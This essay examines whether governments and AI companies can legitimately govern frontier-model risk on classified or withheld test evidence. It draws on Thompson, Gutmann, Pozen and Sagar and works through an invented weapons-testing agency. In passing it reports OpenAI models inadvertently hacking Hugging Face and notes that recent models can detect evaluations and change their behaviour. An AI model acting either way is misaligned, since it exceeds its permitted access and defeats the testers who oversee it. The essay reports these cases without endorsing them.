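# Democratic legitimacy of governing AI risk through restricted evidence

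## What is withheld about AI risk, and what democratic legitimacy requires

Companies and governments test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to learn what harm the models could do or help someone else do. They publish some of what they find. The rest is restricted evidence, which only selected people may see because a government has classified it, a contract forbids its release, or a company has chosen to keep it private. When a government acts on restricted evidence, the citizens who must live with its decision cannot check the grounds for it. People have long asked whether such decisions about war, diplomacy and policing can still have democratic legitimacy, meaning a rightful claim on those citizens, and the same question now applies to decisions about AI.

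### Findings about AI risk and the reasons for restricting them

A finding may be a test result or an incident. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers at the AI company Anthropic had used one of the company's models to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that models from OpenAI, another leading developer, inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face that same month, and that OpenAI later said in a report that it could have reacted sooner.

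The withheld evidence may also be an estimate of what a model could help someone do. OpenAI judged in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and said it would at first limit the model's strongest abilities in that area to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Estimates are the least certain of these findings because they go beyond what a model did in a test to what a person might do with it. They rest on assumptions about that person's skill and resources, and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell how much it depends on those assumptions.

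The public could read about all of these, but it has only a partial account of a discovery announced on December 5, 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, did not name the vulnerable algorithms, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

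The most obvious reason to withhold a finding like this is that it would help attackers, who could use an account of how to break a cipher as instructions. Such secrecy need not hide anything shameful. *Publicity* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia, which would fail if the state announced the date because the suspects would hide, even though nothing about the plan is unjust. Governments also have reason to withhold findings when publication would reveal intelligence sources. If an agency tests a model against what it knows of a rival's networks, publishing the score may reveal how much it knows and perhaps how it found out.

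Companies also withhold information as trade secrets. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the program's proprietary method. It let judges keep using COMPAS, but only with written warnings about its limits and never as the deciding factor in a sentence.

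Some of these reasons matter more to the public than others. Nearly everyone benefits from keeping a working attack from criminals, while secrecy about a firm's methods mostly benefits the firm. The reasons also stop applying at different times. A weakness in a cipher loses most of its danger once people stop relying on the cipher, but a human source may need protection for decades. A good reason for withholding a finding today may therefore no longer apply in three years, and it may justify keeping the finding from newspapers but not from a court.

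### Five layers of secrecy

The public learned a fair amount about the December findings, so "secret" is too crude a description. Five things can be open or closed in a case like this, and the table shows how open each was in the companies' statement.

| Layer | What it covers | The December 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|
| That testing takes place | Whether anyone examines models for a given danger | Public: the companies say that they test models' cryptographic abilities before release |
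| The rule for what is withheld | Who may hold findings back, on what grounds and for how long | Not given, beyond the fact that the companies consulted the government |
| Criteria and thresholds | What testers look for, and how serious a result must be before someone acts on it | Not given |
| Results | What the testers found | Partly public: the weaknesses exist and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards |
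| Methods | How the testers found it | Withheld |

Governments can disclose some parts of a policy while withholding others. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a US executive order, announced that the government would test frontier models but made the benchmarks classified. By September, CBS News reported, the government had not released the framework under which developers take part. Freedom-of-information law provides an example of the opposite arrangement, in which the rule is public but the existence of a document is secret. In what American lawyers call a Glomar response, an agency refuses even to confirm that a document exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the practice remains defensible because legislators can openly debate which grounds justify such a refusal, and checks ensure that agencies use no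 others.

This separation has limits. Publishing a result reveals that a test took place, and a small disclosure in one layer can reveal information in another. In a post reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company "were briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. He then told readers to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used families of encryption. His warning helped defenders decide what to replace, but it also showed attackers where to look.

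Partial disclosure also confuses people. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, urged their operators to "immediately" speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. On the same day the NSA and two other US government offices said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the danger was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged as investors tried to make sense of the warnings. The two messages may well be consistent, since a threat can be serious and still some way off. But readers without the results could not work out how serious this threat was or how soon it might arrive.

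All five layers concern evidence that somebody already has, and disclosing all of it would not guarantee an accurate picture of the risk. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so the testers themselves may have the wrong answer. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy for COMPAS, a simple statistical tool that any trained reviewer could assess, but it does less for a frontier model. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis drawn from six cases that a single analyst rated, but the caution does not depend on the ratings, because publishing a flawed test result does not correct it.

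### What democracy asks of a decision

**Legitimacy.** Social scientists often treat legitimacy as a matter of belief. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its people have faith in its authority, whatever their grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this descriptive sense from a normative one, in which legitimacy means that the authority is justified. Democratic legitimacy is a normative idea, the quality that gives a government's decisions a rightful claim on the citizens subject to them. The difference matters for restricted evidence because officials can win the public's trust with a reassuring announcement and still lack the right to decide as they did. If a government bars a model because of a test that no outsider may see, the people who wanted to use the model must obey without reasons they could weigh for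 themselves.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a government legitimate. Some ground legitimacy in the agreement of the governed, others in reasons that every reasonable person could accept, in equal participation, or in good results. Consent, accountability and contestation are more specific demands, and a government can meet one while failing another.

**Consent** is citizens' agreement, direct or through representatives, to a policy or to the rule under which officials make it. John Locke made it the main source of political authority in the seventeenth century, and his modern follower John Simmons holds that only actual consent can confer that authority. Immanuel Kant required only that everyone *could* have agreed to a law. Under Kant's version, an official relying on secret evidence can always claim that the public would agree if it could read that evidence. Simmons replies that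 hypothetical agreement may show that a policy is justified, but not that anyone authorized it. Restricted evidence can also undermine actual consent. If voters re-elect a government because it calls a model safe, but a classified test found the model dangerous, they have not agreed to the government's real policy.

The "or" in the definition allows two kinds of agreement, which require different information. To agree to a particular policy on AI risk, citizens need at least the gist of the results. To agree to a rule about who may keep results secret, and on what grounds, they need to know only the rule, which can be public while results and methods stay hidden. Critics of consent theory, from David Hume onwards, doubt that citizens have ever agreed to much of what governments do, and a vote for a party with two hundred policies is weak evidence that the voter agrees to a rule about classified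 benchmarks.

**Accountability** is a relation in which decision-makers must inform and answer to someone who can judge and sanction them. The standard analysis is by the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), who calls that someone a "forum". It may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. His account contains three conditions:

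- Information: the decision-maker is obliged to tell the forum what it did and to explain why.
- Debate: the forum can put questions, and can dispute both the information and the conduct.
- Judgment: the forum can pass a verdict, and the decision-maker may face consequences.

Scholars have disputed whether the last condition requires sanctions. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions because, without it, there is only the "non-committal provision of information". For the same reason, he holds that transparency helps accountability but does not amount to it. By his conditions, the December joint statement was disclosure rather than accountability. The companies chose its contents and addressed it to the general public, and it gave no particular body the chance to question them. Their earlier report to the government comes closer to accountability, but the statement does not make clear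 whether officials could have penalized either company for what it had done.

Bovens describes democracy as a chain of delegation from voters to representatives to ministers to agencies, in which each holds the next to account. Restricted evidence can prevent voters from doing this even when representatives and ministers still can, because voters who cannot learn a test's results cannot judge whether a minister who ignored them deserves to lose office.

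**Contestation** is the ability of those affected by a decision to challenge it before a body that can change it. The idea owes most to the philosopher Philip Pettit and the republican tradition, which defines freedom as independence from arbitrary power. Pettit (2009) wants citizens to check their government at elections and also between them, individually and in small groups. Accountability can exist without contestation, as when a committee censures a minister a year after a decision but the people harmed by it never get a hearing. Secrecy directly hinders contestation, because a developer that believes an agency has overrated its model's danger cannot show the mistake if it is not allowed to see either the threshold or the result. Similarly, defendants scored by COMPAS can appeal against a sentence but cannot inspect the program that contributed to it.

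### Correct decisions and legitimate ones

Whether a decision is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is correct. Suppose the US government handled the cryptography findings exactly right, withholding only facts that would have helped criminals and giving every warning at the best moment. It would still be fair to ask who gave it, or the two companies, the authority to choose what the rest of the world should know. Now suppose a legislature debates and passes a law putting an expert agency in charge of such choices, and the agency, following the law carefully, clears a model that turns out to be dangerous. The agency had the right to make that decision, even though it was mistaken.

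Most theorists distinguish legitimacy from justice, though they draw the line in different places. John Rawls holds that unjust institutions can be legitimate, but that just institutions always are. Pettit holds that each can exist without the other, so a state that imposes a just order in the wrong way is illegitimate. Instrumentalists reject the distinction, or nearly so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Arneson and Steven Wall make legitimacy depend on how good the outcomes are, and value democratic procedure only so far as it produces good ones. If they are right, a secret decision that protects people well needs no further justification to be legitimate.

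Restricted evidence makes the instrumentalist position unusually hard to defend. An instrumentalist can coherently say that what matters is whether a decision is good, not whether the public can tell that it is. But this gives citizens no basis for deciding whether to accept the decision, because secrecy prevents them from checking the outcome in advance and sometimes afterwards. The argument from emergency has the same problem. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have both asked whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence for what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing. Someone has to establish that the evidence is robust, and if it is secret, the people who vouch for it will often be the people who want to act on it. Cristina Lafont's objection to rule by the better informed also applies. She argues that citizens are owed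 a justification as equals, and that they are not obliged to defer blindly to experts, even when the experts are right.

Three views differ on when officials may legitimately withhold evidence from the public. The first holds that secrecy is legitimate only if the public, directly or through its representatives, has already openly approved its existence, scope and reasons. The contents may then stay hidden. The second, more demanding view holds that citizens are owed in full the rules that govern them and the reasons for those rules, so officials may conceal particular facts but never the criteria by which they decide. The third holds that officials who hold office legitimately may keep secrets when the public interest requires it, without asking the public first.

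## The view that secrecy is legitimate when the public has authorized it

The view that the public must authorize secrecy in advance owes most to the American political theorist Dennis Thompson. In *Democratic Secrecy*, first published in 1999, Thompson (2004) noted that the US government was creating more than three and a half million new secrets a year, and that until recently even its rules for classifying documents had been secret. Other scholars had studied the laws and abuses of secrecy, he complained, but most had neglected the democratic values at stake.

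### Policies that publicity would defeat

Thompson starts from the dilemma that accountability needs publicity, but some policies voters would approve of stop working once officials announce them. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, quotes Thompson's explanation that people cannot evaluate such policies "because the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process". Thompson called this the "Heisenberg uncertainty principle", after the physical limit on how precisely anyone can measure a particle. Pozen (2010) writes in *Deep Secrecy* that officials who asked the public to approve a secret directly would risk losing the advantage they think the public wants them to keep.

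Chinen gives the example of American codebreakers, who broke Japan's diplomatic code in 1940. If the government had published the decoded messages, Americans could have judged its policy towards Japan much better. But Japan would then have changed the code, and later decisions would have been less well informed. A democracy could sensibly accept a poorly informed debate now for the sake of better decisions later. Chinen warns, however, that officials may keep postponing disclosure forever.

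Thompson describes this as a conflict between two democratic demands, rather than between democracy and national security. Citizens want policies that work and officials who answer for them. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) develops this idea through freedom-of-information law. When a legislature decides which government records people may see, it also decides which they may not, so the same democratic act creates both the right to know and permitted secrecy. Such a law can constrain even an intelligence service. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Belgrade organization that had asked Serbia's intelligence agency for classified information. The agency had defied an order from the country's information commissioner, and the court treated that defiance as a breach of the human right to receive information. The ruling depended on a domestic rule and an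 official outside the agency who applied it.

Thompson would respond to the dilemma by lifting the veil of secrecy "just enough to allow for some degree of democratic accountability", rather than by giving up either the policy or accountability. Officials can keep a secret temporarily and let the public judge the policy afterwards, or they can keep a secret partially. Thompson's examples of partial secrets include the US military's former "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members and the custom of leaving politicians' private lives alone when they have no bearing on policy.

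Temporary secrecy still reduces accountability while it lasts, so Thompson wants the public to debate openly whether officials should keep a kind of secret, and on what terms, without learning the secret itself. He calls this second-order publicity, and it results in publicly authorized secrecy. He requires that a secret promote democratic discussion of a policy's merits, and that citizens and their accountable representatives be able to deliberate about whether it does.

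The condition about promoting discussion is hard to apply to dangerous knowledge. Keeping the design of a weapon secret may save lives, but it does not obviously promote discussion. One could read Thompson broadly, to mean that a public unable to keep any secrets could never choose a policy that depends on one, and so would have less to deliberate about. Even on that reading, the condition about deliberating openly is the one that limits what officials can do.

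### Gutmann and Thompson's criterion

Thompson had already worked out a more exact test with the political theorist Amy Gutmann in their book *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Before the policy takes effect, citizens must be able to judge whether it is acceptable, and once officials have carried it out, citizens must be able to examine what was hidden.

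Rahul Sagar illustrates the criterion with secret prisons in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), though he thinks the criterion fails. A government would need citizens' approval to have secret prisons at all, but it could refuse to discuss any particular prison. The example shows that the criterion concerns authorization, not justice. A majority might approve of gravely unjust prisons, and ruling them out would require a separate argument about rights.

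Pozen divides the process into three stages. First, the people decide how much transparency to give up and for what purposes. Officials then act, and the public may not know whether it approves of what they are doing. Finally, the public finds out and judges. If officials have kept to what the people granted them, Pozen regards the exchange as a victory for democracy rather than a concession to necessity. The advance decision provides consent, though only to a rule, and the later review provides accountability. People must know that a secret exists before they can demand an explanation and contest it.

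Restricted evidence does not fit this scheme perfectly. Gutmann and Thompson had in mind a known policy with hidden details, such as a war with secret battle plans. When a government bars an AI model because of a secret test, the ban is public but the reason for it is hidden. Citizens can therefore agree in advance to a rule that lets officials act on such tests, but not to the particular ban.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much can go wrong in this gap. As Chinen recounts, the US government argued openly for war, partly on the basis of classified information, claiming that Iraq had weapons programmes and links to terrorists. Congress and the United Nations debated the case at length, but both claims turned out to be false. People knew that the government was relying on secret intelligence, and they could judge the policy afterwards, but that was too late to prevent the war.

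Thompson concedes that second-order publicity does not work in every case. It fails when the controversial part of a policy is specific to one case, officials cannot reveal that part without defeating the policy, and the effects are irreversible. Iraq nearly meets these conditions, if one accepts that publishing the intelligence would have exposed its sources. Second-order publicity also fails when even a general discussion would defeat the policy. In such cases, Thompson sees only two options: trusting representatives to examine the policy in private, or holding a public debate in very general terms. He admits that neither usually provides adequate accountability.

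### Why deep secrets cannot meet the criterion

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction between deep and shallow secrets in a 1988 book about private law. For example, a secret is shallow if an employee knows that her boss met colleagues to discuss her performance but does not know what they said, and deep if she does not know they met. She can ask about the meeting, or decide that asking is not worth the trouble, only if she knows it took place.

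Gutmann and Thompson applied the distinction to governments, and Pozen revised it because governments are more complicated than a boss and an employee. A state secret may be deep for most citizens, shallow for a few journalists and fully known to two committees. He therefore places state secrets on a scale, and four features determine how deep a secret is:

- How many people know that something is hidden. Pozen imagines a plot by the CIA to assassinate a foreign prime minister. The secret becomes shallower as more people learn that the agency is planning something, and it also becomes harder to keep.
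- What sorts of people know. A group of intelligence officers with similar training and loyalties is unlikely to object to the plot. A few Justice Department lawyers might, since assassination is illegal and their main job is to enforce the law.
- How much they know. It matters whether people understand that officials are withholding information, what it roughly concerns and how they might go about finding out more.
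- When they know. If the government reveals the plot the day after the killing, Pozen would still call it a deep secret, because nobody outside could influence the decision.

Publishing the rules for secrecy makes secrets shallower, but some more than others. A public executive order now sets out the rules for classifying US government documents, so citizens know how officials create secrets. They can guess that the government classifies the names of undercover agents it uses against terrorists, but citizens during the Second World War could not have guessed that it was running radiation experiments on human subjects. Gutmann and Thompson treat those experiments as a deep secret. Pozen points out that they might count as shallow by a formal test, because Congress had declared war openly and everyone expected secret military work. He still thinks they were deep, because they were so unexpected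 that the public had no real notice of them.

This raises what Pozen calls the problem of specification. Almost no secret is deep if it is described generally enough. Everyone knew in 1943 that the government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone outside the project could have known that it was developing a nuclear weapon. Gutmann and Thompson's distinction between a policy and its details has the same weakness. An official who wants to hide something can call it a detail of a broader policy that the public has approved, and neither Pozen nor anyone else has a formula for deciding how broad is too broad. Pozen's best suggestion is to ask what people could reasonably have expected.

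The deepest secrets fail the criterion almost by definition, because citizens cannot decide in advance about a policy whose existence they do not suspect, and they have no reason to ask for a review of it later. Pozen accepts the public's presumed consent as a justification for shallow secrets, where an official may have legal authority and good reason to believe that people would agree. He rejects it for deep secrets because the official cannot check what the public would think without asking so many people that the secret would become much shallower.

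Pozen thinks that even a law passed by voters would not make it legitimate for the president to keep deep secrets. The voters would be agreeing to actions they knew nothing about and could never learn about, check or influence. He compares such a law to a vote to give up the right to vote. The comparison is a little strong, since the voters could repeal the law at the next election. But they would have to decide whether to repeal it without knowing anything about how officials had used it.

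Pozen allows that some deep secrets may be harmless. He imagines that the US Centers for Disease Control discovers a new virus and says nothing while it investigates, for fear of starting a panic. If the virus turns out to pose no danger, silence may look like the right choice. But he objects that the agency's expertise in disease gives it no special ability to weigh the risk of panic against people's interest in taking their own precautions, and that by telling nobody, it makes that choice alone. An agency that discovers a dangerous AI model and tells nobody would be doing the same. Pozen says a government can at most defend deep secrecy as the lesser evil in an emergency, which is an argument from necessity, not consent.

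### An invented case: a model that helps with a weapon

Suppose a legislature has created an agency to test frontier models before release. The agency finds that one model gives serious help to someone trying to build a weapon that could kill many people, and it forbids the developer to release the model until the developer removes that ability. The table shows one set of arrangements, also hypothetical, that would come close to meeting Gutmann and Thompson's criterion.

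| Layer | What must be public | What may stay hidden | Who approves the secrecy | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That testing takes place | The agency tests models for help with weapons and can block a release | Which model it is testing this month | The legislature | When the law comes up for renewal |
| The rule for what is withheld | All of it: who may withhold findings, on what grounds and for how long | Nothing | The legislature | When the law comes up for renewal |
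| Criteria and thresholds | The standard in words, for example that a model must not make such a weapon much easier for a non-expert to build | The test questions and the exact score that counts as failure | The legislature for the standard, an outside reviewer for the rest | Whenever the agency changes them |
| Results | That a model failed, and what the agency did about it | What the model explained | The outside reviewer, within a fixed number of days | Every year |
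| Methods | A general account of how the agency tests | The prompts and the model's answers | The outside reviewer | Every few years |

Whether something should be public or secret depends on how much disclosure would reduce its usefulness. Chinen cites the intelligence scholar Michael Herman, who observes that some sources are more fragile than others. An enemy can change a code as soon as it learns that someone has broken it, but it cannot hide a large army from satellites for long. Test questions are fragile like the code, because developers who knew them could train a model to pass without making it safer. The general standard that models should not help people build weapons is much less fragile, because someone who wants to build one learns very little from reading it.

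The legislature has to approve the rule because a government can publish a rule without asking for consent. The US classification order is public, but a president issues it, so the executive both writes the rules and keeps the secrets. For individual decisions to conceal something, Stirnimann argues in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy* that officials should answer to at least one other "pair of eyes" with no ties to the concealing authority. In the invented case, this might be a judge or a commissioner whom the legislature appoints. The agency could not dismiss the reviewer or decide which files the reviewer sees.

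Deciding when to disclose is harder. If nobody outside the company can use the model yet, the agency can announce the failed test immediately. If the model is already on sale, criminals would learn from an announcement which product to buy. The criterion allows the agency to wait while the developer fixes the model, provided that the law already permits the delay, sets its length, and specifies who can extend it. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017) describes this pattern as "times of confidence", when officials may work unseen, followed by times of evaluation, when they must explain what they did.

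Bruno gives a real example that resembles the invented one. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested whether the wrong people could buy dangerous radioactive material. Its investigators secretly set up a shell company, obtained a licence from state regulators in Texas and bought the material. Announcing the test would have made it worthless. The office kept it secret only as long as necessary, then published a report explaining its covert methods. Afterwards, the federal nuclear regulator stopped letting state officials handle such applications.

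The weapon test cannot fully follow that pattern. In the licensing case, the regulator could close the gap, and describing the trick then did little harm. Instructions for a weapon may be as dangerous in thirty years as they are today, so the public may never be able to review "the details of the policy after it is implemented", as Gutmann and Thompson require. People can still review the agency's conduct, including how many models failed, how often the outside reviewer disagreed with the agency, and whether developers in fact removed the abilities. The answers themselves would have to go to the reviewer, which brings back Thompson's unsatisfying option of trusting someone to look in private. Sagar doubts that such overseers can do the job.

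The problem of specification also arises here. Suppose the agency finds the dangerous ability and, instead of telling the developer to remove it, secretly passes the model to a military laboratory that wants to use that ability. Voters who approved a law to keep dangerous models off the market had no notice that the agency would help put one to use, though officials might call the transfer a detail of the testing programme. By Pozen's reasoning, the transfer would be a deep secret inside a public programme, and the law would not have authorized it.

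### Sagar's objection

Sagar argues that Gutmann and Thompson's criterion cannot control officials as intended. Giving reasons for keeping a secret can compromise it. For example, intelligence agencies will neither confirm nor deny the existence of what he calls black secrets, because either answer would help an adversary. Someone must therefore estimate the harm from explaining a secret, and this will presumably be the executive, which already estimates the harm from disclosing secrets. It can then declare that an explanation would be dangerous and give none. If citizens insist, it can give reasons so general that they reveal nothing.

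The objection builds on Sagar's wider complaint about transparency. People want to scrutinize the executive because they fear that it abuses secrecy, but only the executive can say how much harm scrutiny would do. Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". His example is Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general under George W. Bush, who said that warrantless surveillance had been "extremely helpful in protecting America" but that he could not give examples because the programme was classified. Citizens who distrusted him therefore had no evidence to examine. Sagar says that rejecting every such claim would not help them, because they agreed to official secrecy on the assumption that some information must stay hidden.

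In the invented case, the agency might say that even stating its standard in words would help an adversary work out what the government fears, and that it can tell the public only that it tests for "serious risks". The criterion would then produce a public debate about almost nothing. The argument is persuasive that officials will try to limit disclosure in this way, but weaker on why they must succeed, because it assumes that the executive has the last word on how much to explain. The executive often does in practice, but a legislature can change that distribution of power.

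### The dispute over the intelligence budget

Sagar's own evidence is the budget of the US intelligence agencies. The Constitution requires the government to publish from time to time "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money, but for decades officials refused to disclose even the total that these agencies spent. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, told Congress that if the government published a single figure, people would immediately ask what it included and why it had gone up or down, and the debate would very shortly reach "the details of our activities".

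Federal judges did not test this prediction themselves when they upheld the CIA's refusal to release current and historical budget figures in two cases brought by a researcher named Aftergood. In the second case, in 2005, the judge said that Aftergood's belief that disclosure would be harmless did not matter, because the law had entrusted the decision to the director of central intelligence. These rulings fit a pattern described by the legal scholar Margaret Kwoka, whom Bruno cites. She says that federal courts systematically fail to review the government's secrecy claims independently in freedom-of-information cases.

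The budget was never an especially deep secret by Pozen's measure. Everyone knew it existed, many people knew roughly what it covered, and members of Congress could look at it. This makes the case more damaging to Gutmann and Thompson, because it shows that a shallow secret can still leave the public with almost nothing to discuss. Citizens knew that officials were hiding the amount on the general ground that disclosure would expose sources and methods. As Sagar says, it is hard to see how public deliberation could restrain abuse when people knew only that there was "an intelligence budget of an unknown amount".

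The refusal had been less consistent than Sagar suggests. The CIA released the total for 1997, $26.6 billion, during an earlier lawsuit, and released the figure for 1998 as well before it went back to refusing. In 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, Congress took the decision away from the executive by requiring the director of national intelligence to publish the total for the national intelligence programme after each financial year. The law carried out recommendations of the commission on the September 11 attacks. That October the director announced a figure of $43.5 billion. He refused to say how the money was divided among agencies, although the commission had recommended publishing that too.

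The slide into details that Colby warned of did not happen. The government still publishes annual totals but keeps most of the breakdown classified. A much fuller account of the budget became public in 2013, but it came from documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, and the leak did not depend on the published totals. From the third year onwards, the law also allowed presidents to withhold the figure if they told Congress that disclosure would damage national security, but they have let the figures be published. Outsiders cannot be certain that no foreign government learned anything useful from the totals, since evidence of that would probably be secret. But officials who believed Colby's warning would have had good reason to use the exemption.

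This counts against the strongest version of Sagar's objection. The executive controlled the decision because a statute gave it control, and a later statute reduced that control. Legislators decided for themselves what the public should know and made publication compulsory, without having to persuade the agencies to offer better reasons. Accountable representatives openly debated whether the secret was worth keeping and decided it was not, which is close to what Thompson hoped for.

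It is a modest victory, however. Congress took decades to act, and did so only after a catastrophic attack had led to an inquiry into the agencies. The public gained one number a year, from which it can learn little about whether the agencies spend the money wisely or lawfully. One exaggerated warning also doesn't prove that officials usually exaggerate. A budget total is an easy case because it reveals no methods or sources, and disclosing it did not require revealing finer details. A malicious reader may learn much more from the score at which a model fails a weapons test.

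The budget dispute suggests that a legislature should write a minimum of disclosure about AI testing into the law, rather than let the agency decide each year how much explanation is safe. The law in the invented case might require the agency to publish its standard in words, along with how many models it tested, how many failed and how many findings it withheld. But legislators setting that minimum would know less than Congress did in 2007, when members could read the intelligence budget and judge for themselves whether publishing its total was dangerous. A legislature writing rules for future models has to decide what the public should be told before anyone knows what the tests will find, and it will probably ask the agency's own experts for advice.

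## The view that citizens are owed the rules and the reasons

Gutmann and Thompson would let officials hide the details of a policy that the public has openly approved. A legislature might therefore treat the exact standard by which an agency judges AI models as a detail, and let the agency classify it. Defenders of a more demanding view reject that arrangement, whoever voted for it. They accept that officials may hide facts, such as an informant's name or a model's answers to dangerous questions, but they hold that officials owe everyone subject to a decision the rule behind it and the reasons for that rule. Someone who must obey a decision made under a hidden rule cannot tell whether the official followed the rule, misread it or made it up.

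### Kant's publicity test

In 1795 Immanuel Kant wrote that a political action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is "incompatible with publicity". A principle fails this test if announcing it would turn everyone against it and so defeat its purpose. Kant thought that only injustice could provoke such opposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its own territory. If the large state announced that it considered such annexations justified, small states would quickly unite against it, so Kant concluded that the principle was illegitimate.

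To apply Kant's test, an official imagines how an ideal, rational public would receive a principle. Real citizens may never hear of it, so even a secret principle can pass if the official decides in private that rational people would accept it. Kant also applied the test to principles rather than to acts. A surprise police raid can therefore pass, since the police can announce that they sometimes surprise criminals.

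The result also depends on how generally the official words the principle. The encyclopedia gives the example of judges who aim to keep the peace but let people believe that they aim at justice, because people accept verdicts more readily when they think them just. The judges could not announce this without defeating their purpose, but they could safely announce the broader principle that officials may mislead people about which of two legitimate goals they are pursuing. An AI agency could likewise pass Kant's test by declaring that it holds back models that are too dangerous, without explaining what "too dangerous" means. Kant never specified how general the principle should be, so officials can evade his test in the same way they can evade Gutmann and Thompson's distinction between a policy and its details.

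It is also not obvious that a plan is unjust because publicity would ruin it. By Kant's own account, a ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute rebels, since the announcement does him no harm. A secure tyrant may therefore pass the publicity test where a weaker government would fail. The American philosopher David Luban suggests counting failure against a principle only when people would resist it on morally good grounds. This standard would count the objections of citizens to deception but not the resistance of gangsters who hide from the police. It improves the test, but an official who applies it alone still decides which objections are good.

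Luban therefore gives actual publicity a larger role. He argues that the best way to make officials choose policies that could survive publicity is to make it more likely that those policies will be made public. An official who expects a decision to be reported has reason to find out what people would object to, while one who expects permanent secrecy can imagine a public that agrees with him. Luban grants that wise people are few, but he notes that it hardly follows that the few who lead are wise. Anyone who wants to hide a policy because leaders know better must first show that the country's way of selecting leaders favours good judgment.

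Research on whether publicity improves officials' behaviour has mixed results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The political theorist Jon Elster expects an audience to push speakers from selfish arguments towards impartial ones, even if they are only pretending to be impartial. But Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than in private. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that publishing the minutes of central bank meetings makes experts less willing to dissent. These findings are about the discussion before a decision, while Luban's argument is about the resulting policy. A government can let its advisers argue in private and still publish the rule they settle on, with the reasons for it.

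John Rawls wanted public reasons as well as public rules. He thought people who argue for using political power should offer reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept as free and equal persons, and should rely on "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view". He also preferred principles of justice that everyone knows, can follow, and can see others following. One argument for this is that people who cannot see the constraints on their lives cannot understand and accept them as their own. Rawls was writing about a society's basic principles, but the argument applies at least as well to an agency's rules, since most people deal with the state through rules of that kind.

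The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice can require things nobody can state precisely. In wartime Britain, people expected each person to "do his bit", though no one could have said exactly how much sacrifice that meant. Defenders of public rules reply that vagueness is tolerable when the burden on citizens is small compared with the benefit, and becomes harder to accept as the burden grows. An AI agency might use this reply to excuse a vague or hidden standard by arguing that losing access to one model is a small burden compared with preventing a catastrophe, but people cannot check the size of the danger when the evidence is secret.

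### Evidence that only one side can see

Officials often defend a disputed policy by saying that they have proof they cannot show. Sagar calls this an appeal to suppressed evidence. His example is Attorney General Gonzales, who defended warrantless surveillance in 2006 by citing classified successes. People who wanted to know whether the programme had worked could only decide whether to trust him, and their opinion of him was not evidence about the programme.

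Sagar argues that state secrecy damages the three usual ways in which citizens oversee a government. Elections suffer because voters and rival candidates cannot judge a record they cannot see. In 2006, a candidate who thought the surveillance useless could not have shown that it had caught nobody. Public opinion suffers because people must get their information from the officials they are supposed to judge. Sagar cites Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who studied half a century of American opinion data and concluded that control over information about foreign affairs had let successive administrations lead public opinion rather than follow it. Public deliberation suffers because the participants do not have the same information. Gonzales's critics could dispute the law and the cost to privacy, but neither they nor his supporters could show whether the programme worked.

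People can respond to withheld evidence with general distrust, and Rawls recommended something like this for war. He thought citizens should be willing to resist the government's claims because states often have predatory aims and people tend to defer to them. Sagar objects that such distrust has to rest on something other than the evidence, such as earlier lies. The distrust may stop some bad policies, but it doesn't help people tell an honest official from a dishonest one, and applying it consistently would lead them to reject the state altogether. He concludes that citizens need either the evidence itself or confidence that officials have withheld it fairly.

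The argument is strongest when a decision rests mainly on classified evidence. If the government blocks a model even though the published tests look reassuring, nobody outside government can examine the case for blocking it. Keeping a test classified does little harm to public debate when published tests already give good reason for the same decision.

Gonzales was also asking for trust that the surveillance was lawful, not just that it worked. *Secret Law* (Manes 2018) recounts that the Bush administration had begun the programme by secretly adopting new and aggressive interpretations of the law, although criminal statutes appeared to forbid this kind of domestic spying. The government had an obvious reason to hide whose calls it was intercepting, but it is much less clear why it had to hide its legal interpretations.

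### Why secret rules seem worse than secret facts

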